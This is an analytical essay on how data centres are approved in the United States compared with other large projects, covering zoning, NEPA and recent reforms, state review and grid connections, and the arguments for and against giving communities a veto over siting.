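# Local consent and public review for data centres, compared with airports, freeways and factories

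## The approvals a large project needs before it is built

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. These servers run websites, payment systems and artificial intelligence models. In the United States, a company needs permission from several bodies, most of them local or state, to build a data centre. Each body has its own rules about when it must notify the public and what it must do with the public's views. Airports, freeways and factories need the same general kinds of approval, but in different proportions. As data centres have grown, residents, planners and developers have come to disagree about whether a community should be able to refuse one or only comment on it, and whether data centres already get approved more easily than comparable projects.

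### A large data centre as a physical object

A large data centre looks like a row of warehouses with few windows. Inside, racks of processors run day and night. Almost all the electricity they use turns into heat, which chillers, fans and pumps remove, in some designs by evaporating water. A substation connects the site to the grid, and diesel generators provide backup during power cuts. A large site can have dozens or even hundreds of these generators, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an advocacy group.

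Planners usually measure a data centre's size by its electricity demand. *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* (Nichols, 2025), a guide for local planners, puts older "hyperscale" sites, the largest class, at 20 to 50 megawatts. Utilities now receive requests for 300 to 1,000 megawatts at a single campus. A campus drawing 300 megawatts around the clock uses about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes.

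Water use varies more among data centres than the public argument suggests. Nichols described AI facilities that use hundreds of thousands of gallons a day. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Virginia legislature's audit commission, found that most data centres in the state use no more water than a large office building, though a few use far more. Water use depends mainly on a data centre's size, computing density and type of cooling. Data centres create few permanent jobs. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, compared with about 1,500 workers at the height of construction.

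### Permission to use the land

Most local governments control private building through zoning. An ordinance divides the territory into districts and lists the uses each one allows. If a district allows data centres outright, the developer gets *by-right approval*, which officials must grant if the project meets the written rules. Planning staff check the drawings against requirements for height, setbacks, drainage and so on, normally without a public hearing.

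*Discretionary approval* is permission that officials may refuse or attach conditions to. Rezonings and special-use permits are both discretionary. A rezoning moves a parcel into a different zoning district, and a special-use permit allows a use that the district permits only case by case. An elected council or an appointed board makes these decisions, normally after public notice and a hearing.

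Many zoning codes do not mention data centres, so planners have to treat them as warehouses, light industry or utilities. Other codes require discretionary approval above a certain size. According to the American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World*, Fairfax County in Virginia permits data centres in most commercial and industrial districts, but the developer needs a discretionary permit above 40,000 square feet in a commercial district or 80,000 in an industrial one. The typical data centre building described by JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, is three times the size of the industrial limit. Atlanta requires a special-use permit for every new data centre.

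Nichols warned that by-right approval can leave neighbours unaware of a project until construction starts. But he did not want officials to rely on discretionary permits alone, because they take longer, make the outcome less certain, and repeat checks that utilities already make. He preferred measurable standards in the zoning code, such as a cap on sound at the property line. Such a cap protects neighbours' sleep, but it gives them no say in whether the campus is built, except when the council writes the code.

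### Federal environmental review

Environmental review is a study of a project's likely effects that officials publish for comment before they decide on the project. The main federal law on it is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). NEPA binds only federal agencies, so it applies to a project only if a federal agency has a decision to make about it.

NEPA applies only to a "major Federal action". Until 2023, only regulations defined the phrase, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Congress then added a definition to the statute, based on whether the action is subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. A federal grant, a lease of federal land or a federal permit to fill a wetland can qualify. If a company builds on private land with its own money and needs only state and local permits, NEPA does not apply, however large the building.

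If there is a federal action, the agency picks one of three levels of study:

- A *categorical exclusion* covers a class of actions that the agency has decided normally have no significant effect. It needs no detailed study, and often the public hears nothing.
- An *environmental assessment* is a shorter study for actions whose effects are probably not significant, or whose significance the agency does not know. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to do the full study.
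- An *environmental impact statement* is the full study, for actions likely to have significant effects. The agency announces that it is starting, asks for comments, compares alternatives and publishes the result before deciding.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the agency to prepare a "detailed statement" of a project's effects, but not to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that an agency that has properly studied a harm may decide that other benefits outweigh it. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) likewise states that "NEPA does not mandate particular results or substantive outcomes." Other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, can forbid a project.

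The required environmental study nevertheless gave opponents leverage, because a court that found it inadequate could halt the project while the agency redid it. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports two measurements of the delay. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that solar and wind projects with full impact statements took 53 months to reach operation if opponents sued, against 38 for the rest. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, studied appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but that litigation still delayed the projects by 3.9 years on average. Neither figure isolates the effect of the lawsuit, because people sue over contentious projects, which might have run late anyway, and cases that reach an appeals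 court are the slow ones. Both figures are for energy projects, not data centres.

### How NEPA has changed since 2023

Four changes in under four years have made the federal process shorter and harder to enforce.

In June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the federal debt ceiling, Congress set page limits for environmental reviews and deadlines of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement. If an agency misses a deadline, the developer can go to court. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *How Does the Fiscal Responsibility Act Reform Permitting and Environmental Review?* (2023) notes that the same act narrowed what agencies must consider.

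In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and opponents argued that its environmental study should have covered the extra drilling and refining that the line would bring. The Court held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects outside its control, and told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope of a study. The reasoning matters for data centres because many of their effects occur off site. An agency that permits a stream crossing on a data centre's site could probably now lawfully leave out of its study a gas plant that another company builds to power the data centre.

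The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had governed how every agency carried out the act since 1978. President Trump had revoked the 1977 executive order behind them, and the council concluded that it could not bind other agencies without that order. It removed the rules by an interim measure in February 2025 and made the removal final in January 2026. Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework, as the law firm Pillsbury observes, so whether the public sees a draft, for example, can differ between agencies.

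The most recent change is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. It gives opponents 150 days to sue over a review, down from up to six years. Only people who raised the issue during the comment period and who allege direct harm may sue. A court that finds a fault can send the review back for correction, but the project may go ahead in the meantime. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

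Objectors would probably lose more from the bill's other provisions than from the shorter deadline, which has drawn the headlines. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a legal memo against the bill as it stood in October, conceded that people who have followed a review can easily decide within 150 days whether to sue. He objected more to provisions that narrow what counts as a federal action, let state or tribal reviews replace NEPA review with no test of their adequacy, and leave the remaining duties unenforceable. The limit on remedies partly supports his view, because if construction continues while the agency corrects its paperwork, the building may be finished before a successful lawsuit produces a better study.

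### State environmental review

Some states, including California, New York, Washington and Minnesota, have their own review laws. These can matter more than NEPA for a private project because they cover decisions by state agencies and, in many cases, by cities and counties. A rezoning can therefore trigger a full study even when no federal agency is involved. California and New York also require agencies to reduce significant harm where feasible, which NEPA does not. However, California's law does not apply to permits that officials have no discretion to refuse, so it does not cover most by-right projects.

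Nichols found that in states without such a law, a large data centre may face little analysis of its water or energy use. Even where there is a review, it may cover the building but not the power lines and utility upgrades that serve it.

### Air, water and power

State environmental agencies, working largely under federal statutes, decide on permits for air pollution and large water withdrawals. A data centre's air permit mostly covers its diesel generators. In Virginia it limits when they run, for how long and how much they emit in a year. Agencies commonly publish drafts of the larger permits for comment, but they decide only whether the emissions meet the standard, so an objection to the project itself carries no legal weight. Congress has also exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA. Most Virginia data centres buy their water from a local utility, which withdraws it, so there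 may be no separate water permit for residents to comment on.

The grid connection is often the slowest step. AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a checklist from the main trade association of American builders, allows 24 to more than 60 months for load studies, contracts and new equipment. The utility decides on the connection, overseen by a state regulator and often a regional grid operator. JLARC found that Virginia's utilities appear able to delay connecting a large customer when transmission capacity is short, but it was less clear whether they may do so when generating capacity is short. The developer and the utility negotiate in private, and the public can usually take part only when the utility asks the regulator to approve a new line, plant or rate. That proceeding can bypass local zoning entirely. The December 2026 act also contains provisions to make data centres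 pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman 2026).

A developer may have spent years on its power supply before a zoning board hears of the project. *Landscapes in Crisis*, a UC Davis study of permitting in 12 states, found that secrecy agreements often hid the details of proposals, and that residents typically had to file public-records requests to see permit documents.

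### Tax breaks and compulsory purchase

A tax incentive can determine whether a project goes ahead, even though it is not a permit. State legislatures usually write one exemption for the whole industry, so the public debate happens when the law is written and not when a particular campus applies. Virginia's exemption, which dates from 2010, frees servers, generators and cooling equipment from sales tax and saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Counties and cities can add their own reductions, and some in Virginia have cut the tax rate on computer equipment to attract data centres. Their governing bodies usually have to vote on these reductions in public.

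Compulsory purchase, which Americans call eminent domain, is the power to take land for a public use in return for compensation. Highway departments and public airports have this power, but a private data centre company generally does not and must find willing sellers. The electric utility usually has it once a state regulator has approved a line. A landowner who could have refused to sell to the data centre may therefore still have to give up a strip of land for the power line that supplies it, and will usually learn of this from a notice of the regulator's case.

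### Notice, comment, consultation, consent and referendum

When people complain that the public "had no say" and officials reply that it did, they often mean different rights. *Notice* is a duty to tell people that a decision is coming. *Comment* is a right to put views on the record. *Consultation* is a duty to hear the public, for instance at a hearing, but officials still make the decision. *Local consent* is a rule that a project cannot proceed unless the local government or its voters agree. A *referendum* puts the question to voters.

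The withdrawal of the NEPA regulations shows that an agency can invite public comment without needing public consent. The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,385 submissions, most of them form letters, and adopted the withdrawal rule unchanged. It answered the substantive points, but it had concluded that it lacked the legal power to keep the regulations, and public comments could not give it that power.

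Rezonings are harder to classify. The county board can refuse one, which gives the local government a right of consent over that site, but residents are only consulted. In Box Elder County, Utah, on 4 May 2026, three commissioners left a room full of worried residents and unanimously approved one of the world's largest data centre projects over a video call. Some residents then filed for a referendum to challenge the approval. Where state law allows such petitions, residents can generally use them to challenge legislative acts such as rezonings, but not permits that staff issue under existing rules.

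### An invented example: 250 megawatts on private land

Suppose a company plans a 250-megawatt campus in a state without its own environmental review law. By Nichols's ratios, the campus would need 1.25 million to 3 million square feet of buildings on roughly 125 to 375 acres, and it would use about as much electricity as 210,000 homes. By JLARC's staffing figure, it would employ 250 to 600 permanent workers. The project uses no federal money and disturbs no wetland, so NEPA does not apply.

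In one version, the land is in an industrial district that allows data centres by right. The company buys it from willing sellers, signs a secrecy agreement with the county's development office and opens talks with the utility. Two years later it files a site plan. County staff check the plan against the code, find that it complies and approve it, as they must. No hearing has taken place, and residents may first read of the campus in a notice about the generators' air permit, or when the utility seeks approval for a power line. Officials in those proceedings cannot decide whether the campus belongs there. Residents can sue, but they would have to show that staff misread the code. If the county board now changes the code, the company may have a *vested right*, which protects a developer from new rules adopted after it has obtained its permits and relied on them.

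If the company puts the same buildings on farmland across the road, it needs a rezoning. The county posts signs, writes to adjoining owners and publishes the application. The planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, then the elected board holds another hearing and votes. The board can refuse, or bargain for wider setbacks, a noise limit or a different cooling system. Depending on the state, residents may be able to petition for a referendum. The Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) covers facilities that will need 100 megawatts or more, but only when the developer applies for a rezoning, a special exception or a special-use permit. The developer of the by-right campus applies for none of these, so the campus falls outside the definition even though it has the same generators and demand for power.

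If the farmland included a wetland, filling it would require a federal permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which would bring the project under NEPA. Even then the study might be slight. The Corps covers many small fills with nationwide permits, which it reviews once as a class and which, under the new act, last ten years instead of five. If the fill were too large for a nationwide permit, the Corps would have to study the project individually, but after *Seven County* it could probably limit the study to the wetland and the ground nearby.

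## The case for letting a community refuse a data centre

In the by-right version of the 250-megawatt example, county staff had to approve the campus and no elected official could refuse it. Many people who live near proposed data centres want to change that, and they have allies in research, law and politics. Sum and Woluchem (2026) argued in *Pennsylvania's Power*, written for the research institute Data & Society, that local governments are best placed to weigh such projects. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) is mainly meant to help campaigners and policymakers stop or slow construction. More than 40 groups endorsed the local and state proposals in its first draft, including Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana and Memphis Community Against Pollution. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Getting It Right* (2026) advises localities on using their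 zoning powers. Politicians from both parties are on this side, and Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the usual partisan divisions over energy and natural resources have not so far applied to data centres.

### Information, refusal and a general halt

These people make three demands that need different arguments, though they often run them together.

The most modest demand is for information, which would not by itself give a community the power to stop a data centre. Kate Hess Pace, who directs the Indiana organising group Hoosier Action, complained in The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats* that public bodies near her had made many siting decisions in private. LeRoy (2026), in *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform*, wants states to require full advance disclosure of a project under both zoning and tax incentive rules. In Congress,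 Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and a Democrat from Delaware have proposed two bills with the same aim, according to KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency*.

A binding local decision is a larger demand. The Southern Environmental Law Center suggests that localities consider ending by-right approval for data centres, or limiting it to small ones, so that larger projects need a public vote by officials. It prefers that elected boards decide, because residents can influence them more easily than appointed ones. Others want voters to decide. Golden State's *Regulate data centers?* (2026) described California cities whose residents could vote on outright bans, after a proposal in Monterey Park set off a campaign there.

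The third demand is for a general halt to construction. The AI Now Institute wants a federal moratorium until Congress has put public protections in place. In Pennsylvania, State Senator Katie Muth, a Democrat, announced a bill for a statewide moratorium in February 2026, and Rosemary Brown, a Republican, signed on as a co-sponsor. A state or federal moratorium can conflict with local consent, because it would forbid a data centre even in a town that wanted one.

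### People who bear the costs should share in the decision

Astra Taylor, a writer and organiser, told The New Republic that Americans are frustrated partly because companies are building data centres without residents' knowledge and consent. Her complaint reflects what political theorists call the all-affected principle, or the affected-interests principle. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, described the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, traced the principle's modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government.

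The argument for local consent starts from the premises that a large data centre significantly affects the people who live beside it and that people should have influence over decisions that significantly affect them. These premises imply that the neighbours should have some influence, but do not by themselves establish that they should be able to refuse. Fung and Gray's forms of influence include a vote, a chance to speak at a council meeting, and even a duty on officials to review how a decision will affect people. A county that holds a hearing and then approves the data centre has already given residents a weaker form of influence.

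Advocates therefore need a third premise, that a hearing is not enough. They can cite cases such as the video-call vote in Box Elder County. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that state and federal permits usually come after local approval, when a project has momentum, and that the officials who issue them are further from the community and less responsive to it. If the locality cannot refuse a project, those officials are unlikely to refuse it later.

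Deciding who counts as affected is a harder problem. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) asked why people who live near one another should vote together. He answered that neighbours have usually dealt with one another more often, more deeply, with more certainty and over a wider range of matters than strangers have. On his account, distance matters morally only as a rough stand-in for those interactions. Because people now regularly affect others far away, he argued, the same reasoning would extend voting rights to some of those distant people. Goodin had national electorates in mind, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a township.

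A data centre also affects people outside the town that hosts it. The next town may share the aquifer, the road or the view. Households across a utility's territory may pay for new power lines and plants. An Indiana law is meant to make data centres pay most of those costs, but the head of Citizens Action Coalition told Fortune (2025) that the first filing under it would leave ratepayers with nearly 40 percent of the bill. People who use the computing services also gain or lose, wherever they live. Goodin's earlier, more expansive version of the principle would have given a vote, through representatives, to everyone whom a decision might possibly affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls that the only coherent reading, but adds that the principle then fails at its original purpose of setting the boundaries of a voting group.

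There are two decent replies. The first is to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Someone who would hear the cooling fans every night has far more at stake than someone whose request a computer in another state could answer just as well. Fung and Gray find this more natural than equal votes, though harder to put into practice. The second reply appeals to self-government instead of affectedness. The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose criticism Fung and Gray summarise, holds that a group with shared values and priorities may govern itself, and that giving affected outsiders influence can undermine this. A township could use this argument to claim authority over its land. But Stilz also thinks a group can govern itself without giving every member an equal vote, so her view does not require a referendum.

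The principle gives neighbours a strong claim to be heard and to have their views carry extra weight, but it does not give one town an exclusive veto. It would fit better with a decision by a county or regional body in which the next town and the ratepayers also had a voice. Goodin treats what people should decide by voting as a separate question from who should vote.

### The burdens are local and the benefits are spread widely

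The next argument is about fairness. The noise, the generators and the loss of farmland affect a few thousand people, while the computing serves customers everywhere and the profits go to shareholders elsewhere. Green (2026), in *The Public is Getting Fed Up With Data Centers*, described communities resisting "corporate impositions that will bring material harms, with few benefits in return," and stressed how few permanent jobs the buildings bring. Green was also urging Democrats to campaign on the issue, but the industry's own staffing figures in the Virginia audit support his point about jobs.

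The usual reply to opponents is that they are NIMBYs (from "not in my backyard"), people who want something built, but near somebody else. Critics tend to mean that they are selfish, or that everyone would lose if every place refused. The philosophers Feldman and Turner argued in 2010 that favouring one's own place is not necessarily wrong, any more than other kinds of partiality are. Schwenkenbecher took up their work in *What is Wrong with Nimbys?* (2017) and examined the charge that opponents of wind farms are free-riders.

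That charge treats siting as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate but all end up worse off if everyone refuses. Schwenkenbecher imagined two towns that between them need two wind farms. To be in a prisoner's dilemma, each town would have to rank the outcomes in this order:

1. The other town hosts both.
2. Each town hosts one.
3. Nobody hosts any.
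4. It hosts both itself.

The critics are right about only some of the people they call NIMBYs, those who rank the outcomes this way. Others would rather have no wind farms than host one, so they are no worse off if both towns refuse than if both host. Others would host both wind farms rather than have none, so they have no reason to refuse, whatever the other town does.

The free-rider charge is even weaker against opponents of data centres than against opponents of renewable energy projects. Schwenkenbecher assumed that a shift to renewable energy is morally required, and clean energy brings a stable climate, from which nobody can be excluded. Companies sell computing capacity, however, and can exclude people who do not pay. Opponents who want no new AI data centres anywhere, as many in the AI Now Institute's network do, are not NIMBYs by her definition. The charge is stronger against residents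 who rely on online banking, video and chatbots but want the servers in another county.

An unfair share of the burden could justify compensation rather than a veto. Schwenkenbecher argues that money cannot make up for some losses, such as a changed landscape, and that nobody can divide these losses among the people who benefit. She concludes that officials should involve the people who bear them and follow a fair procedure. This is a good argument for discretionary approval over by-right approval, but a fair procedure can still end with permission to build.

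Letting every community refuse could also be unfair, because developers may end up in the places least able to organise, which are often poor. The AI Now Institute accepts that restrictions in one place could push projects into neighbouring ones, which is one reason it also wants state and federal limits. In Memphis, residents are fighting pollution of historically Black neighbourhoods by a supercomputer belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. A right of refusal would help such a neighbourhood only if the neighbourhood itself had that right, because residents could still be outvoted if the city or county held it.

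### Residents know things that developers and agencies miss

Residents know which wells run dry in August, which road floods, and what a place is worth to the people who use it. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) argued that the people whose backyard is at stake are sometimes best placed to see the value in preserving it, including value independent of their own interest. Sum and Woluchem made a similar case for Pennsylvania, where more than 2,500 municipalities have their own authority over land use. They argued that standard state rules would suit such varied places badly.

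Sum and Woluchem's main example is Hazle Township. In November 2025 its supervisors unanimously rejected Project Hazelnut, a 1,300-acre campus that the governor had promoted a year earlier. More than 100 residents came to the hearing, worried about utility costs and an estimated water use of nearly 2.8 million gallons a day. A campaigner from the environmental group Food & Water Watch pointed out that the original site was not zoned for data centres. The developer appealed, and the case was still in court when Sum and Woluchem published in April 2026.

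The case shows residents stopping a project, but it is weaker evidence that they knew something the developer did not, because an engineer can estimate water use and anyone can look up the zoning. In some disputes the important knowledge came from outside. When a developer proposed a gas plant to power a campus in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, neighbours could not have worked out the effects of its pollution by themselves. Researchers at Harvard estimated that the plant would emit about 327 tons of fine particles a year and expose more than 17,500 people to dangerous concentrations.

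Local boards can also be poorly informed. Muth's memo for her moratorium bill described local officials under time and financial pressure, facing secrecy agreements and large companies' lawyers and consultants. She took this as a reason to pause, but it could equally be a reason to give the decision to a body with its own engineers. Brown's proposals would address the problem more directly by requiring an independent study of the water supply, and a letter from the utilities confirming that they can serve the whole project, before the developer files a formal application. Local knowledge is mostly a reason for early disclosure and a real hearing. It justifies a power to refuse only when it concerns what residents value, which no outside expert can settle for them.

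### A power to refuse makes a developer bargain

Suppose, with invented figures, that a site is worth $100 million more to a developer than its next-best site, and that the data centre would do $30 million of harm to the neighbours. Under by-right approval, the developer only has to meet the code. If the county can refuse, the developer has a reason to offer more, such as money for the water system. Any package that costs the developer less than $100 million and is worth more than $30 million to the neighbours leaves both sides better off than a refusal would. A community might therefore want a veto even if it expects to approve the project.

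I think this is the most practical of the five arguments, but the law limits the bargain. The Southern Environmental Law Center explains that a board in Virginia can attach conditions to a special-use permit without the applicant's agreement, but in a rezoning it generally has to rely on "proffers", commitments the developer offers voluntarily. Conditions must also relate to the project's impacts and be roughly proportional to them. So a board could require less noise, but probably could not demand a share of the $100 million just because the developer would pay it. The AI Now Institute also favours conditional permits because a local government can revoke one if the operator later breaks its terms.

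A veto is also worth little if the developer has another site that is nearly as good. If the next-best site in the example were only $20 million worse, the developer would move there rather than offer enough to cover the $30 million of harm. Poorer towns may also have little bargaining power, because they need the revenue more than the developer needs the site. Thomas Christiano, another theorist whom Fung and Gray discuss, observed that the party with more at stake in a bargain typically has less power, because its alternatives are worse. Officials can also accept poor terms. According to the AI Now Institute, Crook County in Oregon gave up $29 million of local revenue in 2024 through property tax exemptions for companies, while Meta, which has data centres there, donated roughly $2 million to the county's schools over a decade.

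A refusal does not always stop a project. In Tucson, Arizona, the developer of a data centre called Project Blue continued after the city council rejected it, although the public outcry helped produce a city ordinance on large water users. In North Coventry Township, Pennsylvania, supervisors voted 3–2 against a small data centre and the developer withdrew, citing the opposition. These cases suggest that developers take a hostile board seriously, but they do not show how often the threat of refusal leads to better terms for a project that goes ahead.

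### Siting gives ordinary people a say over AI

The last argument is about AI itself. A few companies are making decisions about AI that could affect nearly everyone's work and safety, and the public has few formal ways to influence them. But the companies need permits to build their data centres. The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We've All Been Waiting For* says it is hard to know what an individual can do about a distant and unaccountable class of technology owners, and that a local fight gives people something to do. A commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, also treats the dispute as one over who will control the infrastructure of the 21st century. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) goes furthest and calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control over AI.

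Land-use law is poorly suited to controlling AI. A zoning board can limit noise, height and water use, but it cannot control how a company trains a model or what the model may do. If permit conditions must relate to a site's impacts, a board that required safety tests of a chatbot would have a weak legal case. A refusal also does nothing to slow AI if the company builds the same campus two counties away. And the same buildings may host hospital records and payment systems, which the objectors don't oppose.

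This argument is also in tension with the first one, because the case for local consent weakens the more it relies on AI's effects. If the reason for refusing is that AI affects everyone, the affected-interests principle favours a national decision, and a township of 10,000 people has no special claim to make it.

Supporters can reply that local refusals work indirectly, by making national politicians pay attention. Some evidence supports this. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, in remarks carried by Democracy Now!, cited more than 100 communities in 12 states with moratoriums when she argued for a federal bill to halt construction until Congress addresses several harms from AI. Bernard (2026), who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that about 11 percent of the newer bills created or increased incentives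 for data centres, down from about 32 percent in the set he reviewed a year earlier. The House has also passed, by a wide margin, a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity, according to *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (News From The States, 2026).

Most of this movement has been on subsidies and electricity bills, though, not AI. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) treats the local fights as a starting point and proposes more direct measures, such as a tax on AI computation and AI systems under public control. Ocasio-Cortez's bill would explicitly tie construction to AI's harms. It would act through Congress, where the distant users, the ratepayers and the next town all have representatives, and it would bind towns that want a data centre as well as those that do not.

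## The case against a local veto

Ocasio-Cortez's bill would take the decision away from towns to stop data centres, while others want to limit towns' power so that companies can build more. President Trump wrote in August 2026 that communities should refuse data centres only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, the industry's national association, lobbies against moratoriums. Christian Britschgi argues from property rights in the libertarian magazine Reason. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a draft policy for faster permits.

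The arguments against a local veto lead to different remedies. If owners have a right to build, no level of government should have discretion to refuse, and the remedy is by-right approval. If the problem is that towns ignore outsiders or the national interest, a state or national government should decide instead, and it might also refuse. For example, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a temporary statewide moratorium in 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

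### A right to build under published rules

Before the vote in Box Elder County, Commissioner Tyler Vincent told the crowd that "everybody has property rights", according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse*. On this view, a community may set general rules in advance but may not judge each owner's project by its popularity.

The main example is Loudoun County, Virginia, where the zoning administrator decided in 2000 to treat data centres as office buildings, which owners could build by right across much of the county. Britschgi (2026) pointed out in *The Joys of Data Centers* that Loudoun now has about 200 data centres, with 47 million square feet of space, which pay for about 30 percent of the local budget. The county ended by-right approval in March 2025, and Kansas City did the same for larger data centres in January 2026. In *The Great Zoning Crackdown on Data Centers*,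 Britschgi argued that the old rule was largely correct because the buildings bring little noise, traffic or pollution. He put the hum that neighbours complain about at 40 to 59 decibels, which is louder than a library but quieter than a pickleball court.

ALEC's *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord* turns the principle into rules. A developer that certified that its project met objective standards would automatically receive a permit. If officials missed a deadline, the application would count as approved. The developer's rights would vest once it had committed capital and filed a site plan, before it had any permits. Neighbours troubled by noise or light would rely on nuisance law.

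The argument is strongest for a company that bought land in a by-right district, spent years arranging power and then saw the council change the code. It is much weaker for the owner of the farmland in the 250-megawatt example, who needs a rezoning. That owner is asking the county to change its published rules, so a right to have the rules followed does not help. Britschgi could reply that the owner should not need a rezoning because American zoning makes it too hard to build almost anything, but that is an argument against zoning in general.

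The rules also have to suit the building. Loudoun's administrator compared data centres to offices long before developers planned today's largest campuses. Britschgi is right that the typical building uses a modest amount of water, as the Virginia audit also found, but neighbours worry most about exceptions such as a campus with its own gas plant. Strict limits on noise, water and generators could deal with many of these cases without giving a board discretion, so a supporter of property rights could accept a demanding code.

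Nuisance law is a weaker safeguard because neighbours usually sue after the building is running, and courts are then reluctant to close it. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant was a nuisance but let it keep operating if it paid the neighbours damages.

A company that has asked the public for a special tax exemption weakens its claim that its building is purely a private matter. On this point, ALEC's draft is more consistent than the industry's usual position, because it would give data centres no better sales tax treatment than other business equipment. At present, 38 states offer data centres some tax incentive.

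### Benefits outside the town

A town voting on a data centre weighs the noise and lost farmland against its own tax revenue, and has little reason to consider the benefits to people elsewhere. Northern Virginia has about 13 percent of the world's data centre capacity. Britschgi noted that when Amazon's facilities there had a brief disruption in late 2025, the payment app Venmo and the British government's tax services went down. He complained that zoning gives neighbours "an effective veto" and that planning boards often ignore global concerns.

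The Data Center Coalition (2026) made a similar argument about a whole state when it opposed a moratorium bill in Maryland. It cited a report by the consultancy PwC, which credited the industry with 7,780 direct jobs in Maryland in 2023, 40,560 jobs in total and $646 million in state and local tax revenue. The coalition also wrote that each data centre job supports six others, which is presumably a national figure, because the Maryland numbers work out at about four. Totals like these probably overstate the loss from a refusal, since some of the people counted would have found other work.

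A town that refuses a data centre does ignore outsiders' interests, but the developer can sometimes pay the town to accept it, without anyone overruling the town. Customers pay for computing, so much of the benefit to them reaches the developer as revenue, and the developer can offer some of that to the town, as in the earlier bargaining example. The case for overruling a town is stronger where the law prevents such a payment, or where nobody pays for the benefit, as with national defence. Where the law is the obstacle, a legislature could also loosen the limits on what a developer may offer.

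Towns can ignore outsiders when they approve a project as well as when they reject one. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found that data centres had helped to raise electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic states and had lowered them in North Dakota, according to Reason. The service found little evidence of a nationwide effect by the end of 2024. A township has almost no reason to weigh these effects, but a state regulator does. The argument therefore supports giving the decision to a wider body, whether or not that body approves the project.

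In Maryland, the coalition itself appealed to local choice, objecting that a statewide moratorium would stop local development authorities from attracting data centres they wanted. It did not say whether a county should be equally free to refuse one.

### How freely a data centre can move

Another worry is that if every town may refuse data centres, none will host them. Britschgi observed that people generally accept that new housing and businesses must go somewhere, but find it harder to accept that data centres need to be built at all.

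A local veto is a more serious problem when a project has few possible sites. A freeway between two cities has to cross every county on its route, so a single county with a veto could block it or demand a very high price for agreeing. Economists call this a hold-out problem. A new runway usually has to be next to the airport it serves, but there are often many places where a data centre could be built.

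Suppose ten counties each have an even chance of refusing a project and decide independently. A road that must cross all ten has about one chance in a thousand of being approved by every county, which is also the chance that all ten would refuse a data centre that could go in any of them. But if each county had a 90 percent chance of refusing, the data centre would be shut out of all ten about 35 percent of the time, and more often if the counties copied one another. The industry also needs many sites. So local vetoes probably become a serious obstacle to the industry only when most suitable places use them.

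Some opponents of restrictions say that data centres move easily. The Niagara USA Chamber (2026), a business group, told Governor Hochul that projects are "highly mobile" and relocate when a state creates uncertainty. Trump wrote in an August post that "plenty of other places" want them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards and poor'*. If that is right, a town that refuses a data centre gives up tax revenue but does little harm to anyone else, so there is little reason to overrule it.

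The chamber's own letter, though, suggests that some sites are better than others. The chamber wrote that Yahoo had built a campus in Lockport, New York, because of the cool air, prevailing winds and cheap hydropower. A company turned away from a site like that could build elsewhere, but its data centre might use more electricity.

Mobility also depends on timing and on what the computers do. A company can compare many sites at the start, but by the time a county votes, the company may have spent years on a grid connection that it cannot move to another site. Companies can train an AI model far from its users, whereas cloud providers often want several buildings close together so that one can take over if another fails. *Data center site selection strategy update* (Prisco, 2026) advised developers that access to power no longer guarantees a viable project and that they also need flexibility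 about sites. Keeping a second site ready costs money, but it weakens the claim that one refusal ends a project. Advocates of faster permitting reply that delay itself is costly, and some blame citizen participation for part of the rise in American highway costs.

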